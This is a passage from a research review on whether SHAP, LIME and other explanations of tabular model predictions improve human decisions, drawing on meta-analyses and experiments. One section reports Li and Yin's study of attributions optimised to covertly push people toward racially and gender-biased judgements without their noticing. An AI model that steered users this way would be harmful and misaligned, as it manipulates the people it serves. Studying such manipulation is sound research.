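| Counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Feature attributions had the highest average of the three explanation types, but the differences between types were not significant (p = 0.49). The types may still differ, since the intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals are wide. The average for attributions also covers highlighted words, heatmaps on photographs and charts of a model's overall feature importance, so it isn't an estimate for SHAP or LIME on tabular data.

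Haag suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well it suits the task, so one type could help in some tasks and not in others. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't measure how well each explanation suited its task.

The tabular experiments with attributions in Haag's sample had mixed results. LIME made the investors in the lending game less accurate, and the nine people who saw SHAP bars in the income experiment did slightly worse than those who saw only the prediction. Haag reports that attributions improved accuracy and made people agree with the model more often in an experiment by Wang and Ding on predicting product sales. In OpenHEXAI, a benchmark by Ma, Lai and colleagues that used recidivism and German credit data, the effect on accuracy varied between LIME, SHAP and two other attribution methods.

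### Larger effects in weaker studies

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers assignment to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, outcome measurement and selective reporting. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Common problems were missing details about how participants were assigned, exclusions after assignment and no analysis plan written in advance. Haag did not count a missing plan against a study if that was the only concern, because researchers in many fields aren't expected to write one.

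The estimated benefit of explanations was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, rising from 0.05 in the lowest-risk group to 0.28 in the highest, and the differences between the groups were significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably even smaller than 0.09.

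This seems right, though the high-risk figure comes from only nine comparisons in four studies, and those studies may also differ from the rest in their tasks or models. Haag reports a p-value of 0.02 for the middle group, but the interval includes zero, so the evidence for that group is also weaker than it looks.

The pattern was reversed in the comparison with no help, where the effect was 0.62 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.37 in those with some concerns, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Poor methods therefore don't seem to explain why people do better with a prediction than without one.

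### Missing results

Publication bias is a separate problem. If researchers or journals are more likely to publish positive results, small experiments tend to be published only when they happen to find large effects. A common check, Egger's test, measures whether less precise experiments have larger effects.

Haag found no sign of publication bias in the comparison with no help (p = 0.66) or with the prediction alone (p = 0.52). The test can easily miss moderate bias, and published experiments can also be left out of a meta-analysis. Haag had to exclude eight reports because their authors did not supply the standard deviations needed to calculate an effect.

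Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that less precise experiments in their larger collection of human-AI experiments reported bigger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Some of the apparent benefit of AI help may therefore come from selective publication. They found no such pattern when comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

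### An earlier estimate and its tabular results

Schemmer and colleagues pooled only nine articles. They estimated that adding an explanation to a prediction had an effect of 0.07, but with 999 observations, the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30. Giving people both the prediction and an explanation had an effect of 0.59 compared with no help. They counted confidence scores as explanations, whereas Haag treated a prediction with a confidence score as help without an explanation.

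The pooled figures again combine results from images, text and tabular data, but Schemmer and colleagues also show the result of each comparison. The table lists the comparisons that used tabular data and had a prediction-only group.

| Task | Explanation | People with and without it | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Anchor rule | 50 and 50 | −0.55 | −0.95 to −0.15 |
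| Income | SHAP | 9 and 9 | −0.49 | −1.43 to 0.45 |
| Income | Confidence score | 9 and 9 | −0.03 | −0.96 to 0.89 |
| Income | Anchor rule | 50 and 50 | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.68 |
| Insulin dose | If-then rules | 15 and 8 | 0.59 | −0.29 to 1.46 |
| Insulin dose | Similar cases | 15 and 8 | 1.36 | 0.40 to 2.32 |

Only one of the six comparisons tests SHAP, with nine people in each group, and none tests LIME. The six effects range from −0.55 to 1.36 and average about 0.08 with the weights that Schemmer and colleagues used, close to the overall figure.

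The COMPAS result is probably a mistake. Its interval excludes zero, but Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant difference on that task. Schemmer and colleagues had to estimate some values from published plots, which may explain the mismatch. Setting this effect to zero would raise their overall average from 0.07 to about 0.14, still well within the original interval. Haag reused some of their numbers, so the error may have carried over, but one comparison out of 68 would make little difference.

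Schemmer and colleagues also report that AI help with explanations works better for text (an effect of 0.72) than for tables (0.01). Both effects are measured against people working without AI help, so they are weak evidence of what the explanations added. The tabular figure comes from only two articles, and seven of its eight comparisons concern reoffending or pretrial release, where models are only slightly better than people. The eighth is the income task, with an effect of 0.78. The gap between text and tables may therefore be due more to the difficulty of predicting recidivism than to the tabular format.

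### When the model is better than the person

Vaccaro and colleagues asked more broadly whether people and AI together do better than either alone. They collected 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, again mixing images, text, numbers and other data. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23).

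Explanations hardly changed either result. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. The difference from the better of people alone and the model alone was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. This evidence is less direct than Haag's because it comes mostly from comparing different experiments, not groups doing the same task with the same model. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

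It mattered far more whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

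The pooled analyses don't report a separate result for tables. The closest category is numerical data, with 24 effects. In that category, people with AI did much better than people alone (0.84) but much worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−1.08). Tables that combine numbers with categories such as occupation may be in a category for multiple data types, where the second difference was −0.55. For images, that difference was close to zero (0.07). These figures describe AI help in general, but they suggest that people working with table-like data often fail to use much of the model's advantage.

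*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer analysis that seems more favourable to explanations. The researchers used AI agents to collect 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, and found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this exploratory comparison is between experiments, so it doesn't isolate what explanations add to the same AI's answers. The researchers also excluded simple predictive models, so the result doesn't apply to SHAP or LIME on tabular predictions.

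### What an average can hide

A pooled accuracy figure can rise because people follow a good model more often or because they get better at telling good advice from bad, and it does not distinguish the two. In a qualitative review of their nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues found several in which explanations or confidence scores made people accept more advice, but only one in which explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

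The same change in behaviour can then raise or lower accuracy, depending on which cases the researchers choose. In the invented example from the first section, the same increase in agreement raised accuracy by 2.3 points with one set of cases and lowered it by 2.8 points with a harder set. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the standardised effects would be 0.23 and −0.28. A meta-analysis would average them to roughly zero, although people changed their behaviour in the same way both times.

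Averaging can also hide a problem with a comparison group. For example, the two fraud experiments disagree mainly because their model-only results differ.

Standardising also distorts comparisons between experiments that test people on different numbers of cases. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments measure a person's accuracy over as many as 500 images and others over as few as 15. If everyone had a true accuracy of 70%, luck alone would produce a standard deviation in measured accuracy of about 12 points over 15 cases and 2 points over 500. A two-point gain would then count as a small effect of 0.17 with 15 cases and a very large one of about 1 with 500. Real participants also differ in skill, so the contrast is usually less extreme.

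### Small effects or effects that cancel out

An average effect near zero can mean that explanations make almost no difference anywhere, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others. In the second case, a company would need to know which setting it was in before adding an attribution panel.

The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. It was 50% in Haag's comparison with the prediction alone and 86% in the comparison with no help. I² doesn't measure how large the differences are, but a prediction interval shows this by giving the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. For explanations compared with the prediction alone, Schemmer and colleagues reported an interval of −0.59 to 0.74, so the effect in a new setting could be considerably harmful or beneficial.

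Haag's larger sample of 68 comparisons suggests a narrower prediction interval, roughly −0.35 to 0.55 if we treat all the comparisons as equally precise. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average barely changed (0.10), but I² fell to 15% and the implied interval shrank to about −0.1 to 0.3. Removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike, so this second interval is probably too narrow. Still, it suggests that explanations had small effects in most of these experiments, with a few exceptions in both directions, rather than large gains and losses that cancelled out across the whole sample.

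There are too few comparisons to tell whether SHAP and LIME attributions improve decisions based on tabular predictions. The lending game and the product-sales experiment had opposite results, and a bank or hospital can't infer from either what to expect from its own model and staff.

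## Why attributions can raise agreement without improving discrimination

SHAP and LIME calculate attributions from the case and the model, and the person usually already sees the case and the model's prediction. This makes the small average benefit of explanations less surprising.

### What an attribution can add

Let *Y* be the true outcome, such as whether an applicant repays a loan, *X* the facts of the case, *f* the model and *E* the attributions. For someone who fully knows the case and the model,

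$$I(Y;E \mid X,f)=0.$$

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *E* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *X* and *f*. It is zero because that person could calculate *E* from *X* and *f*. LIME's random sampling doesn't change this, because the random draws are independent of whether the applicant repays.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this for decisions. Their ideal decision-maker knows how cases, predictions and explanations relate to outcomes, and earns the same average payoff with or without an explanation. By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing for this decision-maker, who can get the same information from the features. Yet in many experiments, predictions without explanations have made people more accurate. Attributions could therefore still help people,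 but only by making up for something people don't know or don't manage to do.

Attributions could improve discrimination in several ways. A fraud analyst with a minute per order may overlook an odd shipping address until she sees a long bar beside it. A new loan officer may learn from the bars which features usually go with default. An experienced officer may see that the model relies on a reason she knows is wrong. But Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that someone who knows neither how the features relate to the outcome nor how often the model is right cannot judge an attribution. That person would need more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

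Attributions can also tell people something new if the model uses facts that the screen otherwise leaves out. In that case, listing those facts might help as much as showing the attributions.

Part of a SHAP chart repeats the score, because the values add up to the prediction minus the baseline. If the baseline is 30% and the prediction is 70%, the chart tells someone who has both figures only how the 40 percentage points divide among the features. A reader who takes several long bars as further support for the 70% is counting the same evidence twice, much as the investors in the lending game did with competitiveness.

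### When a mistake would show

Attributions can help people tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones only if they look different when the model is wrong and people can recognise the difference. In this invented example, a model gives three loan applicants the same 70% chance of default. The figures are in percentage points.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
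| Baseline | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Missed payments | +22 | +20 | +3 |
| Existing debt | +15 | +16 | +5 |
| Income | +6 | +7 | +35 |
| Years in current job | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Predicted chance of default | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| What happened | Defaulted | Repaid | Repaid |

The charts for A and B are almost the same, and both would make sense to a loan officer. B repaid because she found a better job two months later, which nobody could have known from her application. C's chart has one very long bar for income because someone entered his monthly income as 300 instead of 3,000. An officer who checks the figure against his payslip will find the mistake.

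*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes an even starker case, in which two loan applications are identical but only one borrower defaults. The model makes the same prediction for both, and SHAP would give both the same attributions. Under the usual definition, following the prediction counts as appropriate reliance for one applicant and overreliance for the other, although the user sees the same information for both. Fok and Weld would rather judge reliance by whether the model was more likely than the person to be right, given what was known at the time.

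Even when wrong predictions have stranger charts, the difference may be too small to act on. Suppose a model is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and its charts fall into three groups.

| What the chart looks like | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 630 | 225 | 74% |
| Odd | 63 | 30 | 68% |
| Reveals a data error | 7 | 45 | 13% |

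A person who always follows the model gets 700 cases right. Rejecting only the predictions with a visible data error raises that to 738, but also rejecting those with odd-looking charts brings it back down to 705. An odd chart makes an error slightly more likely, but the model is still right about two times in three when one appears.

The explanations in the credit experiment for the UK's financial regulator likewise helped people find wrong data but not bad reasoning.

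### Trust in anything that looks like an explanation

If most charts look sensible whether or not the model is right, they could persuade people that the model is competent. People would then follow more of its predictions, both right and wrong, as in the numerical example in the first section.

The best evidence for this comes from a text task. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which the model did far better than they did. Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate from the results that, compared with showing the prediction alone, highlighting the words the model relied on raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (95% interval 3 to 10). People also accepted the model's answers more often with random highlights than with none. Random highlights can't show which predictions are wrong, so accuracy probably rose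 because people became more willing to follow a good model.

But people don't trust every panel, as the fraud analysts' suspicion of the placebo explanations showed.

### Anchoring on the prediction

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number or answer one has just seen and adjust too little. An attribution chart might strengthen anchoring by giving people reasons for the prediction before they have thought of any against it.

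In earlier work, Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged defendants' risk of rearrest. Some saw a model's prediction from the start, and others made their own judgement first. Those who judged first came closer to relying on the model as often as they should have, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Anchoring may therefore affect how much people agree with a model more than how well they discriminate.

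That experiment had no attributions, and people can also anchor on a prediction shown alone. Anchoring can explain a further rise in agreement only if the attribution chart makes people adjust less from the prediction. The apartment-price experiments offer some support for this, since people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prices unless they had made their own estimates first or received a warning.

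### The effort of checking

People may also accept a prediction because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of a correct answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its usual explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

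In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance, presumably because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check, and people who saw them followed wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. If people treated any explanation as a sign of competence, the directions should have made them follow more wrong answers. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

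In another study, participants followed fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. This suggests that some overreliance is a choice to save effort.

People can tell from a highlighted path whether the suggested answer is right, but they can study every bar in a defendant's SHAP chart and still not know whether he will reoffend. The effort account may explain why people skip attributions, but it doesn't imply that reading them would help much. In the COMPAS task of Alufaisan and colleagues, people who took longer were no more accurate.

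### Predictions nobody can check

Fok and Weld think this difference explains most of the field's disappointing results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They list 29 experimental tasks and ask whether people given an explained recommendation did better than both people alone and the AI alone. This clearly happened in five tasks, where people solved mazes or answered questions and could use the explanation to check the answer. It also happened in three others, but there the recommendation and a confidence score were enough without an explanation. None of these eight tasks involved tabular predictions.

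The list fits Fok and Weld's account well, but they already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Their account also sets a high standard, since an attribution could improve people's decisions without making them better than the model.

They identify two problems that apply directly to attributions. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as in the prediction for applicant B. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who rejects its reasoning may reject a correct answer. Someone who avoids that mistake still has to work out the case alone, so the explanation saves no time.

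Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that an explanation can help without letting anyone verify the answer. It may contain a clue that is useful when combined with other things the person knows. The similar cases described earlier helped in this way when the model had been wrong about both. Information about the model as a whole could help too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that parole decisions became fairer when people saw a chart of the model's overall bias, which the attributions for a single candidate don't reveal.

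The disagreement is partly about what "verification" means. Fok and Weld treat it as a matter of degree, so a strong clue could count as partial verification. Both views imply that a typical SHAP chart will be of little help to a reader who can't connect it to anything outside the model.

### How much anyone could gain

Sometimes even a perfect explanation would have little to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating the best attainable performance before running an experiment:

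$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing.$$

*R*<sub>∅</sub> is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each outcome is, and *R*<sub>X</sub> is the average payoff of one who also makes perfect use of the features. The difference is the most that the features can add to the average payoff.

Suppose 100 defendants fall into three groups that people can recognise from their records. Forty have a 25% chance of reoffending, 40 have a 60% chance and 20 have a 75% chance. On average, 49 reoffend, so someone who ignores the records does best by predicting that nobody will, and is right 51 times. Someone who knows the risk in each group predicts reoffending for the second and third groups and is right 30 + 24 + 15 = 69 times. If people with a bare prediction are already right 66 times, attributions can add at most three correct answers, because the other 31 mistakes are unavoidable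 without more information.

The recidivism experiments are close to this situation. It is hard to know how near those models were to the true limit, but even a model at the limit would make many mistakes that no attribution could expose.

Reviewers can exceed this limit if they have information the model lacks. Guo, Ustun and Hullman would test for this by treating people's unaided decisions as an extra feature. If an ideal decision-maker could do better with these decisions and the model's features than with those features alone, people must be using such information. For a fraud team or a hospital ward, this test could be more informative than another comparison of explanation methods. Comparing *R*<sub>X</sub> with the best payoff attainable from people's decisions alone also helps, because an explanation can't add information people already use.

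In experiments where people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that the explanations added little information beyond what was already in people's own judgements. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

The earlier study by Guo and colleagues used a related benchmark, an ideal choice between the person's answer and the AI's. For the fake hotel reviews, the ideal choice was only slightly better than always following the AI, because people's own answers added little useful information to the AI's.

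A lack of room for improvement can't be the only reason, though. Guo and colleagues found considerable room for improvement on the law-school admission questions described in the first section, but explanations didn't produce a significant gain.

The benchmarks can also measure how much an explanation conveys by itself. In a medical example with chest X-rays, Guo, Ustun and Hullman imagined an ideal decision-maker who saw only the explanation. Explanations that showed similar cases were more informative than SHAP or LIME, but all of them conveyed much less than the full patient information. They caution that the order may differ for real people, who see the explanation alongside the case.

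### Attributions designed to steer people

Attributions can influence people's decisions strongly enough for someone to exploit that influence. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, first recorded how 78 people judged incomes and 80 people judged recidivism with the help of a model's predictions and attributions. Most of these attributions came from SHAP or LIME, and in the rest the researchers had hidden or exaggerated some features. They then trained a neural network for each task to predict people's decisions from the case, the model's prediction and the attributions. The networks correctly predicted 74% of the decisions about income and 79% of those about recidivism.

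Next, they used the networks to search for attributions that would push people towards a chosen answer. The search started from random numbers instead of real SHAP or LIME values and didn't need access to the prediction model. The attributions only had to support the model's prediction on balance, so that the chart wouldn't openly contradict it.

In the hostile version, the target for income was a high income for every man and a low income for every woman. For recidivism, the target was that every Black defendant would reoffend and no white defendant would. New participants saw either these attributions or ordinary SHAP or LIME attributions, with the same predictions for the same cases. The income comparison had 233 participants, and the recidivism comparison had 252.

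The altered attributions made decisions less fair in both tasks (p < 0.05). Li and Yin measured fairness by the difference in false positive rates between groups, for example how much more often people wrongly expected Black defendants to reoffend than white defendants. The p-values are evidence that the shifts were real, but they don't measure how large the shifts were.

People who saw the altered attributions rated them about as transparent, useful and easy to understand as others rated SHAP and LIME, and they trusted the model about as much. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong, but they infer this from the ratings rather than from a count of people who detected the manipulation. Some may have found the altered charts strange without rating them lower, and ordinary SHAP and LIME charts can also look strange.

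A helpful version of the same method made people significantly more accurate than SHAP or LIME did in both tasks. It altered the attributions to covertly steer people towards an answer that combined the model's prediction with independent human judgements, which generally did better than either alone. This doesn't contradict the information argument, because the altered attributions were no longer calculated from the case and the model alone, and the screen could simply have displayed the better answer. No group saw only the prediction, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary SHAP or LIME attributions help.

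Li and Yin's result shows that people sometimes respond to the content of attributions. The eight versions of SHAP described earlier had no reliable effect on accuracy, but Li and Yin chose the attribution values specifically to change decisions.

### Higher confidence without higher agreement

Explanations don't always raise agreement. SHAP bars had little effect on agreement in the income experiment, and overreliance hardly changed in the peer-to-peer lending pilot. In the lending game, LIME led investors to overrule the model more often.

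Confidence can rise even where higher agreement can't explain it, as it did among the fraud analysts, who had no classification to agree with.

One reason explanations may raise confidence more than agreement is that agreement has less room to rise. If someone already agrees with the model on 75 of 100 cases, an explanation can increase agreement only by changing their mind on the other 25, but it can increase their confidence on all 100. In the 75 cases where they already agree, a chart that fits their view may feel like confirmation.

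Decisions can also change while people's feelings about the model stay the same, as happened in Li and Yin's experiment. A company that surveys its reviewers about trust could therefore miss a shift in their decisions.

Higher confidence can still do harm if it stops a reviewer from seeking a second opinion when the model is wrong. However, the fraud analysts didn't escalate fewer orders when they felt more confident.

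## Changes to the display and the order of work

If reviewers skim attributions or treat them as reassurance, a company can keep its model and change when reviewers see the model's output or how much of it they see. Several such changes have reduced overreliance in experiments, but few of these experiments used SHAP or LIME, and some of the best results come from tasks with images or text.

### Deciding before seeing the prediction

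People who commit to an answer before seeing the model's have less reason to anchor on it. In Green and Chen's experiment on defendants and loans, participants who gave their own estimate, then saw the model's and could revise, scored slightly higher than those who saw the model's estimate from the start (p = 0.041 for defendants and p = 0.019 for loans). Neither difference would remain significant after correction for the four designs compared with the plain estimate, but this design had the highest scores in both settings.

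Part of the gain appeared before participants saw the model's estimate for a defendant. Their initial estimates scored 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the model, so they had apparently learned something from its estimates for earlier defendants. They may just have learned to give fewer extreme answers.

Participants did not get better at judging the model. They gave its estimates no more weight when those estimates scored well, and those who rated the model as more accurate had tended to see it perform worse.

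Deciding first also seemed to shrink the racial gap in the model's influence. When the model's estimate was higher, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 0.38 to 0.07. However, Green and Chen measured influence relative to each person's own first estimate in this group, and relative to the average unaided estimate in the other groups. The 0.07 therefore excludes any bias already present in the first estimate.

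This group saw no attributions. In the apartment-price experiments, though, visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting inflated prices when they made their own estimates first, so estimating first may also limit the harm from explanations.

Asking people to judge each case before they see the advice requires an extra answer per case and may increase underreliance. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged X-ray images first made less use of advice that was more accurate than they were.

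*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a variation for pretrial risk assessment. After the person makes a first estimate, they see the algorithm's estimate only if a learned rule predicts that it is likely to be more accurate than theirs. People no longer have to judge when to rely on the algorithm, which they do badly, but the benefit depends on the accuracy of the rule's predictions.

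### Making people wait or ask

Making people wait or click a button before they see an explanation might get them to think about the case first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with photographs of meals, so their results are not evidence about tabular data. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, made suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, click a button or wait 30 seconds.

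| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Immediate help | Decide first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People's accuracy rose 19 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people did about five points worse when it was right. The same changes would have lowered their overall accuracy if the AI had been right 90% of the time.

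The three designs did not differ significantly. Participants found them more complex than immediate help. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort. Some of the clinicians mentioned earlier wanted to open explanations only when a prediction surprised them, but nobody tested whether doing so improved their decisions.

### Showing only the features people consider relevant

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tried to make explanations easier to check by removing what people would consider irrelevant. Their evidence comes from text. Participants saw a model's prediction and the words LIME marked as important, and judged whether movie reviews were positive. The selective version greyed out words that a second model predicted people would find irrelevant.

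In the first experiment, with 118 people, each participant in the selective groups trained this second model by giving feedback on ten reviews. They found the task more demanding and were no more accurate. The second experiment, with 161 people, reused earlier participants' feedback. On randomly chosen reviews, overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5% and accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%.

The model was right on half of these reviews, so the figures also imply that underreliance fell slightly, from 6.4% to 4.9%. People got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which would also help with a more accurate model. But accuracy did not improve on a fixed set of 20 reviews, and no group saw the prediction alone.

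With the method, the share of highlighted words that supported the true answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5% on wrongly predicted reviews. It probably worked because people know which words signal a good review. Few people know as reliably what leads to a loan default. Lai and colleagues also expect tabular data to be harder because a feature's importance can vary nonlinearly from case to case.

A filter can also hide useful warnings. A filter based on clinicians' expectations might have removed the urea nitrogen bar that made one clinician question the sepsis advice. Choosing features by the size of their attributions is simpler, but selective SHAP did not improve predictions about defendants.

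### Evidence for every option, without a recommendation

Tim Miller, one of the researchers behind *Towards the New XAI*, argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against whichever options the person is considering, and doesn't necessarily recommend one. Le and colleagues tested this on house prices in Ames, Iowa, using a measure called the weight of evidence:

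$$W_i(h) = \log P(x_i \mid h) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{not } h),$$

where *h* is an option, such as a high price, and *x*ᵢ is one feature of the house. If 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of the others have a fireplace, a fireplace has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. Adding up the weights assumes that features are independent, so a house with good construction and a good kitchen may get credit twice for the same underlying quality.

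In the main experiment, 302 laypeople judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was right about six of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices without a prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
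|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People shown evidence for all three prices had the best Brier score (p = 0.016 against those shown the prediction with its evidence) and took no longer. They avoided far more wrong predictions than the first group did and rejected only somewhat more right ones. This is the clearest tabular result in favour of a different display, though all three groups had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score from always putting 50% on the chosen price.

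The advantage also depends on the model being wrong often. Even if everyone who avoided the model's error had picked the right price, the third display would lead to fewer correct answers than the first if the model were right more than about 76% of the time. No group saw the prediction alone or worked without help, so the experiment can't show whether the display is better than the prediction alone.

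In a second experiment, researchers asked 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence for all three prices cited it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one expensive house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, and everyone with this display chose medium.

The result may not carry over to yes-or-no decisions. With only two options, a feature's weight for a legitimate order is its weight for fraud with the sign reversed, so a second panel would add no information. The display could still hide the prediction, but this can lead people to reject many right answers, as it did in the evidence-only group. Some of that group's trouble came from not knowing which price the evidence referred to, which a clear label could fix.

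### Attributions in words

A written summary could help reviewers who find charts slow or confusing. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short stories about credit applicants, pupils and football teams. Lay readers found the stories convincing in 93.2% of evaluations, and data scientists in 77.8%.

How convincing a story sounds is a poor test of an explanation. The researchers told GPT-4 whether the prediction was right, information a reviewer's software wouldn't have. One of the printed stories also describes an applicant as living in his own house, although the table above it lists him as renting. In a later survey, people answered questions about the model and made a hypothetical credit decision, but the decision had no known right answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report in *Human Decision-Making with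 Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that the stories greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning but didn't change how often their decisions agreed with the model.

Marusich and colleagues measured the decisions of 320 people, who predicted incomes or pupils' results. They saw either GPT-4o's prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o both made the predictions and wrote the explanations, so the explanations were not SHAP values put into words.

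The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). Participants followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. They also took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive text, even though the timer started only when all of it had appeared.

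*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard of explanations in an experiment where 306 people decided on loan applications. It reports increased reliance, with clear patterns of overreliance. Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations for recidivism predictions, which let people change a defendant's details, and found that they did not improve accuracy.

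Written summaries could also make bad data look normal. When Lukassen and colleagues gave their language-model judges inputs unlike the training data, the judges seemed to flag fewer unreliable predictions if they had a summary of the SHAP values. It is unclear whether people would react the same way.

### Choosing features that people understand

A clear sentence about "serum creatinine" still won't help someone who doesn't know what it is. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore changed the model's inputs in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026). They asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on customers leaving a phone company and one on physical signs of smoking. From the eight or nine most informative features, they kept the five that people understood best. In the smoking data,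 age and weight replaced two blood-test results.

A template then turned the SHAP values into sentences. When 59 people rated explanations separately, those with understandable features scored only 1.0 and 0.1 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50, and neither difference was significant. When another 60 people chose between two explanations of the same case, the estimated chance of preferring the understandable features was 64.5% for the phone data and about 71.5% for the smoking data. Neither group used the explanations to make decisions.

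The models were about as accurate with the five understandable features as with the five most informative ones. But limiting a model to five features can lower its accuracy. On the smoking data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for smokers and non-smokers) was about 75.5% with five features and 83.1% with all 24. A company could avoid this loss by keeping the full model and explaining only its most understandable features, but the explanation would then leave out some of what drove the prediction.

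### A review screen for one loan application

Suppose a model flags a loan application as having a 60% chance of default. The screen below uses only elements that researchers have tested and lists them in the order the loan officer would see them.

| Step | On the screen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application alone. The officer enters her own estimate, 30%. | **Better decisions:** a small gain for laypeople judging loans and defendants (Green and Chen) |
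| 2 | The model's estimate, 60%, as a number and a simple graphic. | **Better decisions:** predictions often help, and a visual display of the probability added a little on income, credit and school data |
| 3 | Two similar past applications. The model predicted default for both, and both borrowers repaid. | **Better decisions, but weak:** a borderline gain on income data, with 13 people and extra model errors |
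| 4 | A button marked "Why 60%?" that opens a sentence: "Missed payments and existing debt raise the estimate. Nine years in the same job lower it." | **Preference and reported speed only:** people prefer familiar features, and money-mule analysts said summaries saved time |
| 5 | A box for the final estimate, which the officer sets at 40%. | Part of the tested procedure in step 1 |

The similar applications come before the attributions because they show the officer that the model has been wrong about people like this applicant, which she can't work out from the application and the model's estimate. They also provide some of the context that the merchant's fraud analysts asked for. The button keeps the attributions available without making her read them for every case, but the evidence that asking for help reduces overreliance comes from the study with meal photographs.

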